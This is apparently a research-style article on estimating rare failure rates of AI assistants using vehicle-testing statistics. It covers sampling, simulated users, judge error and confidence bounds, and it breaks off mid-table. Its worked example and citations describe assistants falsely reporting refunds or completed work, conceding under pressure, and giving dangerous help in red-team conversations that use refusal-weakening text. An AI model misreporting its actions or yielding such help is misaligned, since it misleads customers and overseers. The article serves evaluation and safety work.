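# Estimating rare failures in AI conversations with methods from autonomous-vehicle testing

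## How vehicle testers look for rare failures, and what carries over to conversations

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics that deals with outcomes too infrequent to count directly. Engineers use it to test autonomous vehicles and aircraft collision-avoidance systems, whose failures are very rare but can kill people. Since about 2024, researchers have also applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because chatbots hold far more conversations in use than a typical test covers. If a chatbot holds a million conversations a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance of happening in any one conversation will occur about once a day, and a test of a few thousand conversations will almost certainly miss it.

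The methods produce examples of failure and estimates of how likely failure is. Developers and regulators usually want a bound, meaning good grounds for believing that the risk is no higher than some figure. The examples and estimates fall short of a bound by an amount that depends on the details of the method, most of which come from vehicle testing.

### From the road to the simulator

Road testing is a poor way to measure a very low crash rate. A mature system may drive an enormous distance without failing, and that record rules out only failure rates high enough that a failure would have been likely over that distance. Software updates add to the problem because the earlier miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. Road tests also put people at risk, and Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*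 that real-world testing can be too dangerous while a system is still in development. In a simulator, crashes hurt nobody, and testers can create unusual circumstances instead of waiting for them.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a small example of such a simulation. A car approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second from 35 metres away, while a pedestrian starts to cross. The car's driving software is the *system under test*, and the world around it is the *environment*. At each time step, a testing program picks a *disturbance*, which in this example is how the pedestrian moves and how much noise the car's sensors pick up. The simulator applies the disturbance, the software responds, and the simulator returns how likely that disturbance was and whether the *failure event*, a collision, has occurred. This repeats until there is a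 collision or time runs out, and the whole run is called a *trajectory*.

Testers need a probability model of the disturbances, which they build from expert knowledge or from data. A score for near misses also helps. Koren and colleagues use the distance between car and pedestrian at the end of the run, so that the search can move towards a collision before it has produced one. In most of this work, testers treat the system as a black box, choosing the inputs and watching the outputs without analysing what happens inside.

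### Three tasks that people confuse, and a fourth

Corso and colleagues distinguish three goals that testers might have. Let $x$ be a sequence of disturbances, $p(x)$ its probability under the disturbance model, and $F$ the set of sequences that end in failure.

- *Falsification* looks for any $x$ in $F$. One is enough.
- *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the $x$ in $F$ with the highest $p(x)$.
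- *Failure probability estimation* adds up $p(x)$ over the whole of $F$: $P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{x \in F} p(x)$, or an integral where the disturbances are continuous.

Finding a failure through falsification is weak evidence about risk. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, testers can almost always cause a failure somehow. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driving software to avoid a collision. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most likely failure.

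The most likely failure is more informative, but it is easy to read too much into it. Koren and colleagues argue that it bounds the likelihood of failures, since every other failure is at most as likely. That bound applies to each failing sequence, but not to their combined probability. Suppose the most likely failing sequence has a probability of one in a billion, and ten million others are each a tenth as likely. Together, those others have a probability of one in a thousand. I would expect a similar gap with text, because every rewording of the same exchange counts as a separate sequence.

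Estimating the probability of failure is the hardest of the three tasks, but it can also accomplish the other two. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that mapping where the failures lie turns up individual failures, from which testers can pick the most likely. Falsification does not produce an estimate in return, because its methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

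The failure rate during a search depends on how the search is done, so it should not be treated as the failure probability. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), simulated users with no particular strategy produced failures in 19.2% of conversations across six models. With the same models, simulated users with a strategy for provoking failures produced them in 82.7%. Neither figure is the rate that actual drivers would encounter.

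Formal verification is a fourth task, and the only one that can prove a failure impossible. Engineers write a mathematical model of the system and its environment, then prove (or check exhaustively) that no sequence of disturbances leads to failure. This is difficult because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of time steps. Lee and colleagues report that engineers often simplify the model or verify only parts of the system. The proof then doesn't fully cover the system in use. Corso and colleagues say verification is generally infeasible for neural networks with millions of parameters, and large language models have billions.

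A weaker guarantee is possible for conversations. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) derive a lower limit on the probability that a model stays safe for a given number of turns against the worst possible user. Multiplying the probabilities for each turn gives a poor limit. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 0.95, the limit drops to 0.60 after ten turns and 0.08 after fifty. They improve the limit by grouping similar states of a conversation, though they estimate some of the quantities in it from samples. A bigger restriction is that the guarantee covers only messages within a few character edits of a reference message, so it does not apply to a user who rephrases the request.

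### The same loop with a language model

A conversation fits the simulation loop quite well. The user's turns are the disturbances, the language model is the system under test, and a judge detects the failure.

| Vehicle testing | Conversation testing | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Target model | The language model under test |
| Source of the disturbances | User model | Whatever produces the user's side: another language model, replayed logs or a fixed set of queries |
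| Trajectory | Conversation | One complete multi-turn exchange |
| Disturbance model | Reference distribution | The stated probability distribution over conversations to which a failure probability refers |
| Collision check | Judge | The program, model or person that decides whether a conversation contains the failure |
| Miss distance, or robustness | Severity score | A graded measure of how close a conversation came to failure |
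| Probability of a collision | Failure probability | The chance that a random conversation from the reference distribution contains the failure |

A *failure mode* is a group of failing conversations that share a cause. A thousand failures may belong to two modes or two hundred, so the raw count is not very informative.

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is *plain sampling* (also known as naive Monte Carlo), which means drawing conversations from the reference distribution and counting the failures. When failures are too rare for that, testers can use *importance sampling*. They draw from a *proposal distribution* chosen to produce more failures, then correct for this by multiplying each failure by its *importance weight*, which is the conversation's probability under the reference distribution divided by its probability under the proposal distribution. For example, a failure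 that is 100 times more likely under the proposal distribution counts as one hundredth of a failure.

A failing conversation can distort the estimate if the proposal makes it much less likely than the reference distribution does, because its weight can then be enormous. A *defensive mixture* limits the weights by drawing a fixed share of conversations from the reference distribution. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed ten.

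### What does not carry over

A search for rare failures in text has very little to guide it. In a driving test, moving a pedestrian half a metre closer to the car makes the run slightly more dangerous, but changing a word in a message may leave the reply the same or change it completely. Text is discrete, and there is no natural distance between a harmless conversation and a failing one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives discreteness as the reason why standard rare-event sampling is hard to apply directly. The number of possible texts is also huge. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words), which allows about $10^{47}$ different outputs of ten tokens, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

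Researchers therefore construct substitutes for miss distance. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures closeness to failure in the internal activations of a judge model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) generates prompts from a space of continuous coordinates, in which a small step at least has a meaning, and scores severity by features of the response such as its length. A score from a judge's activations is closer to an educated guess about what an approaching failure looks like than to a measurement like miss distance.

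The target model is also random in its own right. In the setup of Corso and colleagues, the system and environment are fixed and the disturbances alone determine the outcome. A language model usually draws each token at random, so the same message can get thousands of safe replies and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to the model Llama-3.1-8B. With the randomness switched off, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply; with 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% got at least one. A reference distribution over conversations has to include this randomness along with the user's. Write $u_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ for the reply and $h_t$ for everything before that turn. The probability of a whole conversation is then

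$$p(\text{conversation}) = \prod_t p_{\text{user}}(u_t \mid h_t)\; p_{\text{target}}(r_t \mid h_t, u_t).$$

The user's factor in that product is the difficult one to estimate. Physics limits what a pedestrian can do, and testers can measure how people walk. Nothing comparable limits what a user types, so testers rely on logs or on user models, which are not very lifelike. In the data from *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), people refined their requests step by step in 48.4% of conversations, while simulators that ran on a prompt alone did so in 17.8% to 19.2%. If a failure tends to emerge from repeated refinement, an estimate made with such a simulator will probably be too low. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompt distribution, and they warn against treating those estimates as deployment rates.

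Finally, the user may be hostile. Vehicle testers use the word "adversary" for a search program that picks the disturbances, but some users of language models want the failure, and they read each reply and adjust. It's unclear what fixed distribution could describe them. Wang and colleagues get around this by multiplying the success rate of one automated attack by the fraction of users they assume to be hostile. If one user in a thousand is hostile and the attack succeeds 5% to 25% of the time, the overall rate is between about one in 20,000 and one in 4,000. This result depends on the assumed fraction and holds only for attackers who use that attack.

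### Where the transfer stands in 2026

Researchers already use search methods to test conversations. *ASTPrompter* (2024) applied adaptive stress testing to a language model. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to produce a user model for multi-turn tests. One of its three tasks was to make the target model go back on a correct answer. With a few thousand queries to the target model, the method reached average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% on the three tasks, while fixed tests from existing benchmarks found few or no failures. These are falsification results, because the researchers trained the user model to cause failures.

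Most work on estimating the probability of rare failures still covers only a single turn. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to single queries and leave conversations with a simulated user to future work. Yang and colleagues estimate probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$, but for a fixed prompt. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses no proposal distribution and shifts sampling towards partial responses that look likely to end in the rare event. Eshra and colleagues vary the prompt, but each test is one prompt and one response.

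OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how often undesired behaviours occur in deployment-like conversations, and other researchers have derived statistical guarantees about the probability of failure over stated distributions of prompts or conversations. Eshra and colleagues review this work and judge that it lacks resolution for the rarest failures.

*SCARCE* is probably the closest work to a multi-turn version of the vehicle methods. Wang and colleagues apply staged sampling, which reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare intermediate events, to recorded attack dialogues of 20 turns each. They estimate failure rates for individual turns. These rates do not determine the chance that a conversation contains at least one failure, because a model that has failed at turn six may be much more likely to fail again at turn seven. No one seems to have published an importance-sampling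 estimate for whole conversations with a simulated user who reacts to each reply.

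## Defining the failure, the judge and the distribution of conversations

A claim like "this assistant fails once in 10,000 conversations" has no meaning until testers specify three things: the event that counts as a failure, the judge that decides whether it happened, and the reference distribution that sets how often each conversation occurs. Changing any of them can change the measured failure rate by a factor of ten or more, even when the target model stays the same.

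### The refund example

The following example is invented, and later sections reuse its figures. A shop uses a language model as its support assistant. The failure is that the assistant tells a customer that the shop has issued a refund when it has not, at any point within 8 turns (a turn being one customer message and the reply to it). Failures come in two modes, which never occur in the same conversation:

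- *Mode A*: the refund tool returns an error, and the assistant reports success anyway. This happens in 2 of 100,000 conversations.
- *Mode B*: the customer keeps pressing, and the assistant eventually says the refund has gone through without having tried to issue it. This happens in 8 of 100,000 conversations.

The total failure probability is therefore 1 in 10,000. The testers can run 10,000 simulated conversations, so plain sampling would find one failure on average. Real testers would not know any of these probabilities. The example states them so that readers can compare each method's estimate with the true value.

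Even for this simple event, testers have to decide whether "your refund is on its way" counts, and whether a failure still counts if the assistant corrects itself one turn later or the shop issues the refund the next day. They should decide before they see results, because otherwise they can change the definition to exclude failures they don't like.

The failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per reply or per conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misrepresented what work it had completed in about 259 of every 100,000 replies. If each reply in an 8-turn conversation failed at that rate, the chance of at least one failure per conversation could range from 0.26% to 2.1%, depending on how much the failures cluster in the same conversations.

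### Where the randomness comes from

Four things can vary when testers run the refund test twice: the customer's messages, the target model's decoding (its random choice of each token), the results that the tools return, and the judge's verdict. Write $p(c)$ for the probability of a conversation $c$, including its tool results, and let $J(c)$ be 1 if the judge finds the failure in it and 0 otherwise. Then

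$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_c p(c)\, J(c).$$

The sum averages over the customer, the decoding and the tools, but researchers often average over less. Angell and colleagues fix the query and average over the model's random replies, while Eshra and colleagues switch off the randomness in decoding, so that only the prompt varies. Both call the result a probability, but the two probabilities measure different things and shouldn't be compared. Fixing the customer's message would be a poor choice for a shop, because Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

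The reference distribution includes the refund tool's error rate as well as the customer's wording, but the error rate is easy to overlook. If the tool always works in the test environment, mode A cannot occur, and the failure probability drops from 10 to 8 in 100,000.

The judge's randomness is different because it is a defect of the measurement that customers don't experience. Testers should keep the judge's instructions and threshold fixed, and switch off its randomness where they can. The threshold is part of the definition of the event. Angell and colleagues use a judge that scores replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and count scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. If they counted only scores of 1, they would be estimating the probability of a rarer event.

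### Four ways to build the reference distribution

| Source of the customer's messages | Does the customer react to the target model? | Can testers compute a conversation's probability? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed logs | No | No, they only have samples | Later messages respond to the old model |
| A language model playing the customer | Yes | Yes, if they can read the token probabilities | It behaves differently from people |
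| A graph of queries | No | Yes | It covers only the queries in the graph |
| A synthetic prompt generator | No | In principle | Its prompts may look nothing like real ones |

Logs are useful because real people wrote the user messages. OpenAI's deployment simulation, for example, keeps a logged conversation up to one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. After that reply, the log is much less useful. Mode B takes several turns of pressure, and each complaint responds to the assistant's last refusal. If the new model refuses differently, the next complaint in the log may no longer make sense.

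When a simulated user moves at random between related queries in a graph, the exact probability of any sequence of queries is known. Eshra and colleagues' prompt generator produces a distribution that anyone can reproduce. Both methods are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but neither is designed to imitate a shop's customers.

Only a language model playing the customer reacts to what the assistant says, so it is the natural choice for failures that build up over several turns. The estimate then depends on how closely the model behaves like a real customer.

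### How far simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated users are easier to deal with than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 airline and retail tasks to the same customer-service assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short and 49.0% were polite, compared with 29.0% and 15.3% of people's messages. Simulated customers also used less accusatory language. Mode B depends on customers who push back, so a test with these simulators would probably underestimate its rate.

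Prompting the simulator to behave more like a person did not fix this. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their findings. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The error doesn't always go in the same direction either. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made an assistant look worse than it was on the hardest tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones, so no constant factor can correct for the error. The failures also had different causes. In a sample of failed conversations, the assistant was at fault in 48.9% of those with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. Success rates with simulated users were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English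 and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The assistant's score also depends on which model plays the user. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the assistant and tried seven models as the customer. The assistant's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the assistant asked for it.

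In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that better assistants make worse simulated users, and they trained a model specifically to imitate users. With that model as the user, GPT-4o's performance on coding and maths conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They attribute the drop to greater realism, but it's unclear how much of it realism explains. Zhou and colleagues also saw low success rates with purpose-trained simulators, which they attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions.

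Some results are more favourable. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators with varied user profiles can be an effective, low-cost substitute for human evaluation. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an automated judge gave simulated users higher quality scores than a human reference set (0.851 against 0.772), partly because the simulated users were wordier and more cooperative and had longer conversations. But these results are about typical conversations, and a simulator can closely reproduce an assistant's average rating while leaving out the one customer in a thousand whose messages trigger the failure.

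A new target model poses a further problem because nobody has logs of people talking to it. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this problem by recording shoppers' conversations with a helpful assistant and with a deliberately unhelpful one. They checked whether simulated users reacted to an unfamiliar assistant as people had. Simulators that drew on human conversations adapted more realistically than one that relied on a prompt alone, but all differed significantly from people.

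Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, come closest to measuring the whole gap. For each of 24 simulators, they took 5,000 real and 5,000 simulated conversations, had a language model describe the user's behaviour in each, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Its accuracy ranged from 90.92% to 99.63% across the simulators. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at imitating users who reject a proposed solution or ask for an alternative, but it rarely produced terse messages or blunt orders, and it thanked and greeted the assistant far more often than real users do.

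### What a wrong user model costs

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Let $P$ be the distribution of real conversations, $Q$ the distribution of simulated ones, and $e$ the total variation distance between them:

$$e = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The failure $F$ is one of the events that this maximum covers, so

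$$P(F) \le Q(F) + e.$$

Suppose a simulation gives a failure probability of one in a million, and $e$ is 0.01. The real failure probability could then be as high as 0.010001, which is about 10,000 times the estimate. Running more simulated conversations would not help, because it would make the estimate of $Q(F)$ more precise but leave $e$ unchanged.

This worst case is unlikely because it requires the whole difference between $P$ and $Q$ to consist of failures, but much milder cases are still serious. Suppose 1% of the shop's customers write in angry fragments, the simulator never produces such messages, and the assistant wrongly confirms a refund to one in ten of these customers. These customers alone add 1 in 1,000 to the failure probability, ten times the total in the refund example.

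An $e$ of 0.01 is also very optimistic. When a classifier sees equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, its best possible accuracy is $(1+e)/2$. The lowest accuracy that Mehri and colleagues report, 90.92%, therefore implies that $e$ is at least about $2 \times 0.9092 - 1 = 0.82$. Some of that difference may come from the assistants, since the real users talked to older ChatGPT models and the simulated ones to a Qwen model. But even a tenth of 0.82 would be about eight times the 0.01 assumed above. A classifier that fails to tell the groups apart wouldn't show that $e$ is small, because a better one might succeed.

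Longer conversations make this even harder, because small differences at each turn add up. To guarantee an $e$ of 0.01 over 8 turns by this route, testers would have to show that the simulated customer's behaviour is within 0.00125 of a real customer's at every turn, whatever happened earlier in the conversation.

A bound on the *density ratio* would be far more useful. This is the probability of a conversation under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$. If the ratio is at most $M$ for every failing conversation, then

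$$P(F) = \sum_{c \in F} P(c) \le \sum_{c \in F} M\,Q(c) = M\,Q(F).$$

The error now scales with the estimate. With $M = 10$, if the simulated probability is one in a million, the real probability is at most one in 100,000.

Such a bound is very hard to get because it has to hold for every failing conversation, including kinds that nobody has seen. If real customers can produce a failing conversation that the simulator cannot, $M$ is infinite. Testers have samples of what people write but no formula for its probability, so they can estimate the ratio only where they have plenty of both real and simulated data. Rare failures mostly occur where both are scarce. The ratio can also multiply from turn to turn. If a real customer is up to twice as likely as the simulator to send each message, the ratio over 8 turns can reach $2^8 = 256$. In the figures from Zhou and colleagues, people sent short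 messages 29 times as often as GPT-4o did, which suggests that a factor of two is too low.

A defensive mixture would cap the ratio, but testers cannot build one here because real customers cannot talk to the new model until the shop gives them access. Testers can instead compare simulated and real users on features they suspect matter, such as anger or very short messages, and give more weight to the kinds of customer that the simulator underrepresents. This removes only the errors they thought of. They can defend a claim about the simulated customers, but they should state the assumption needed to extend it to real ones.

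### When the judge is wrong

Suppose the judge in the refund example catches every real failure but also flags 0.1% of the conversations that contain none. In a million conversations, it flags 100 real failures and about 1,000 harmless conversations. About 91% of its flags are false, and the measured failure rate is 0.11%, eleven times the true rate.

Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $r$ its recall, meaning the share of real failures it catches. The measured rate is

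$$m = r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) shows that the relative error is then $f/\theta - (1 - r + f)$. In the refund example, $f/\theta$ is 10, and a judge that missed half of all failures would reduce the relative error by only 0.5. When failures are rare, false positives usually cause most of the error in the estimate.

Missed failures are the bigger concern when the judge flags very little. According to *Catching One in Five* (2026), judges of live multi-turn transaction agents caught about a fifth of the defects. If such a judge flags nothing, its verdicts alone cannot bound the true failure rate, so people have to label some of the conversations.

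The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses human labels to estimate $f$ and $r$, and then solves the equation above for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{m - \hat f}{\hat r - \hat f}.$$

With the exact values, this gives the true rate of 1 in 10,000. But the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so small errors in $\hat f$ have large effects. If the false-positive rate is 0.10% but the testers believe it is 0.09%, their corrected estimate doubles. If they believe it is 0.11%, the estimate drops to zero. Measuring $f$ to within about 10% would take roughly 100,000 human-labelled conversations, ten times the testers' budget.

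*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold instead of the estimate. To test whether the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers would check whether the measured rate is below 0.11%. Even if there were no real failures, the judge's false alarms would produce a measured rate of 0.10%, so the test has to detect a difference of at most 0.01 percentage points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of judge labels and adds limits on how bad the judge can be, which helps if the testers have good grounds for those limits.

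For a rare failure, it is often easier to have people read every conversation that the judge flags, which in the refund example is about 11 out of 10,000. This removes the false positives and leaves only the missed failures, which testers can look for by labelling a random sample of the unflagged conversations. The sample has to be random because people tend to label whatever looks suspicious, and error rates on suspicious conversations are a poor guide to error rates on ordinary ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) treats this selective labelling as a separate test case for correction methods.

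Human labellers also make errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of the positive cases when those cases were rarer. In one experiment where 10% of the items were positive, individual labellers missed more than half of the positives, and pooling several labellers' judgments did not help. Refund failures are a thousand times rarer than the positives in that experiment. Mixing known failures into each batch should make labellers more alert, though labellers in the same experiments raised more false alarms when positives were common.

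Where possible, testers should use records instead of a judge's opinion. The shop's database shows whether a refund went through, so the judge only has to decide what the assistant told the customer. In Jain and Sandhu's telecom tasks, tool records showed that the simulated customer had skipped a required action in 54 conversations, but the language-model judge found nothing wrong with the customer's behavior in 23 of them.

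Judge errors become more serious when the judge's score guides a search, because a search for high scores can't distinguish real failures from false positives. In the refund example, false positives outnumber failures ten to one, so a search that finds both equally easily will return mostly false positives. For instance, a customer might ask the assistant to draft a sample refund confirmation. If the judge gives the draft a high score because it contains the words "your refund has been issued", the search will concentrate on similar requests.

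Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, ran a search of this kind on single prompts. One model rewrote each prompt to raise the score that a judge gave the target model's answer for unsupported claims or faulty reasoning. Of 41 answers that the judge scored at 80 or more out of 100, an expert scored 35 in the same range. But a separate audit found unsupported claims in 577 of the 1,000 answers that the search kept, although the judge had scored about 756 of them at 80 or more. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since half of the searches were looking for faulty reasoning. When a different model was the judge, the success rate for unsupported claims fell from 71.4% to 46.0%. The rewriting also changed some of the tasks, and in an expert's sample of 50 prompts, 7 were no longer answerable from the source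 text.

The best protection is to use one judge to guide the search, and to have a person or an independent judge, whose scores are not used in the search, decide which of the apparent failures it finds are real. From here on, the refund example assumes a perfect judge, so any errors in its estimates come from the sampling.

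## Sampling conversations directly, and what zero failures prove

When plain sampling finds $k$ failures in $n$ conversations, the estimated failure probability is $k/n$. Testers only need a way to draw conversations, not a formula for how likely each one is, so the method works even when the simulated customer runs on a closed model. Long conversations take more computation, but they don't make the estimate less accurate. Plain sampling is therefore the baseline, and a more complex method is only worth using if it gives a better estimate from the same number of conversations.

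### How many conversations an estimate needs

Let $\theta$ be the failure probability. If the draws are independent, the standard error of the estimate (roughly, its typical distance from the true value) is $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. When failures are rare, $1-\theta$ is almost 1, and dividing by $\theta$ gives the relative standard error:

$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{\theta} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\theta}}.$$

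The precision depends on $n\theta$, the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. In the refund example, where the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about a million conversations, which is 100 times their budget.

If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the testers expect one failure in the 10,000 conversations they can run. They find none 37% of the time, because $(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$. They find two or more 26% of the time, which makes their estimate at least double the true rate.

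The testers also learn little about each failure mode. Mode B (the assistant gives in to pressure) shows up at least once in 55% of such tests, and mode A (the assistant hides a tool error) in only 18%. They would need about 150,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing mode A at least once.

### The rule of three

A test with no failures gives an estimate of zero, which nobody should take literally. It does give an upper bound. If the true rate is $\theta$, the chance of $n$ independent conversations without a failure is $(1-\theta)^n$. The 95% upper bound $\theta_U$ is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

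$$(1-\theta_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For the refund test, zero failures in 10,000 conversations gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which is correct but three times the true rate.

The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were above 3 in 10,000, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. This does not mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3 in 10,000, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

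Claiming a lower failure rate requires more test conversations. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure, and a claim of below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. To have a good chance of passing, the assistant's true failure rate must be much lower than the claimed one. An assistant that fails exactly 1 in 10,000 times gets through 30,000 conversations without a failure only 5% of the time, compared with 74% for one that fails 1 in 100,000 times.

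The rule also relies on conditions that are easy to break:

- The conversations have to be independent. Suppose the testers take 1,000 logged openings and run each ten times. If the opening completely determines whether the assistant fails, they have 1,000 independent observations, and the bound is 3 in 1,000.
- The testers can't keep trying until they get a clean result. An assistant with a true rate of 3 in 10,000 passes a 10,000-conversation test 5% of the time. If a team tests ten revised versions and none of the revisions helps, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.
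- The conversations have to come from the reference distribution, so the formula doesn't apply to a search that finds nothing.

Even when all of this holds, the bound applies only to conversations with simulated customers. The total variation distance between simulated and real conversations can easily be larger than the bound, so the failure rate with real customers could exceed it.

### When the test finds some failures

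The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. Let $X$ be the number of failures in $n$ independent conversations. For an observed count $k$, the 95% interval runs from $\theta_L$ to $\theta_U$, where

$$P(X \ge k \mid \theta_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid \theta_U) = 0.025.$$

The upper limit is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures, and the lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing $k$ or more. If $k$ is zero, the lower limit is zero. The refund test has these possible results:

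| Failures in 10,000 conversations | Chance of this result | 95% interval, per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.62 to 8.8 |
| 4 or more | 2% | starts at 1.09 or higher |

The upper limit for zero failures is 3.7 here instead of 3 because the interval splits its 5% error between the two ends. Testers who only want an upper bound can put all 5% at the upper end, which gives the rule of three again.

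The interval misses the true rate of 1 only in the last row, so it is right 98% of the time in this example. Clopper–Pearson intervals are conservative, meaning they contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Simpler intervals based on the normal distribution don't guarantee this and do badly when failures are few; the usual one has zero width when there are no failures.

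### The same arithmetic in miles

Vehicle testers faced this problem first. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to the formula behind the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

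That is the optimistic case, since it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion. More frequent events take far fewer miles to measure. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers.

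Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone. Kalra (2016) points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that a much larger fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the failure-free distance in six weeks. But testing that many cars is hard to distinguish from releasing them.

That is roughly what happened. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million. Its main safety comparison combines fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes, which are common enough to count. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 95% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. This is strong evidence, but Waymo collected it by carrying passengers, so it could not have used it to decide whether to start carrying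 them.

Chatbot developers are in a better position because simulated conversations are much cheaper than miles. They would still need about 1.2 million conversations to show that the refund assistant is 20% better than a benchmark of 1 in 10,000, at the same confidence and with the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. After release, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would reach that number in just over a day, but customers would already have encountered the failures.

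### Fifty conversations at a time

Small samples can be enough when failures are common. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested how often six models gave dangerous help in conversations of five user messages. They started from 68 harmful goals, 28 involving chemical or biological weapons and 40 involving cybercrime. For each goal, they generated 100 related but milder questions and built a graph by linking pairs of questions with moderately similar meanings.

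A conversation is a random sequence of five different questions from that graph. The sequence follows a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities for the next question depend only on the current state, which here includes the questions already used. Wang and colleagues compared four versions:

- questions drawn at random, each with a 20% chance of an added text meant to weaken the model's refusals
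- a path along the links of the graph
- a path that has to end near the harmful goal
- an adaptive path, which tends to move towards the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses.

They drew 50 sequences for each combination of goal and version, had GPT-4o judge the replies, and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for each combination. A model tested on every combination has 272 intervals, based on 13,600 conversations. The results below are medians over the goals in each category, for the version with the highest limits.

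| Target model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% to 82% | 72% to 94% |
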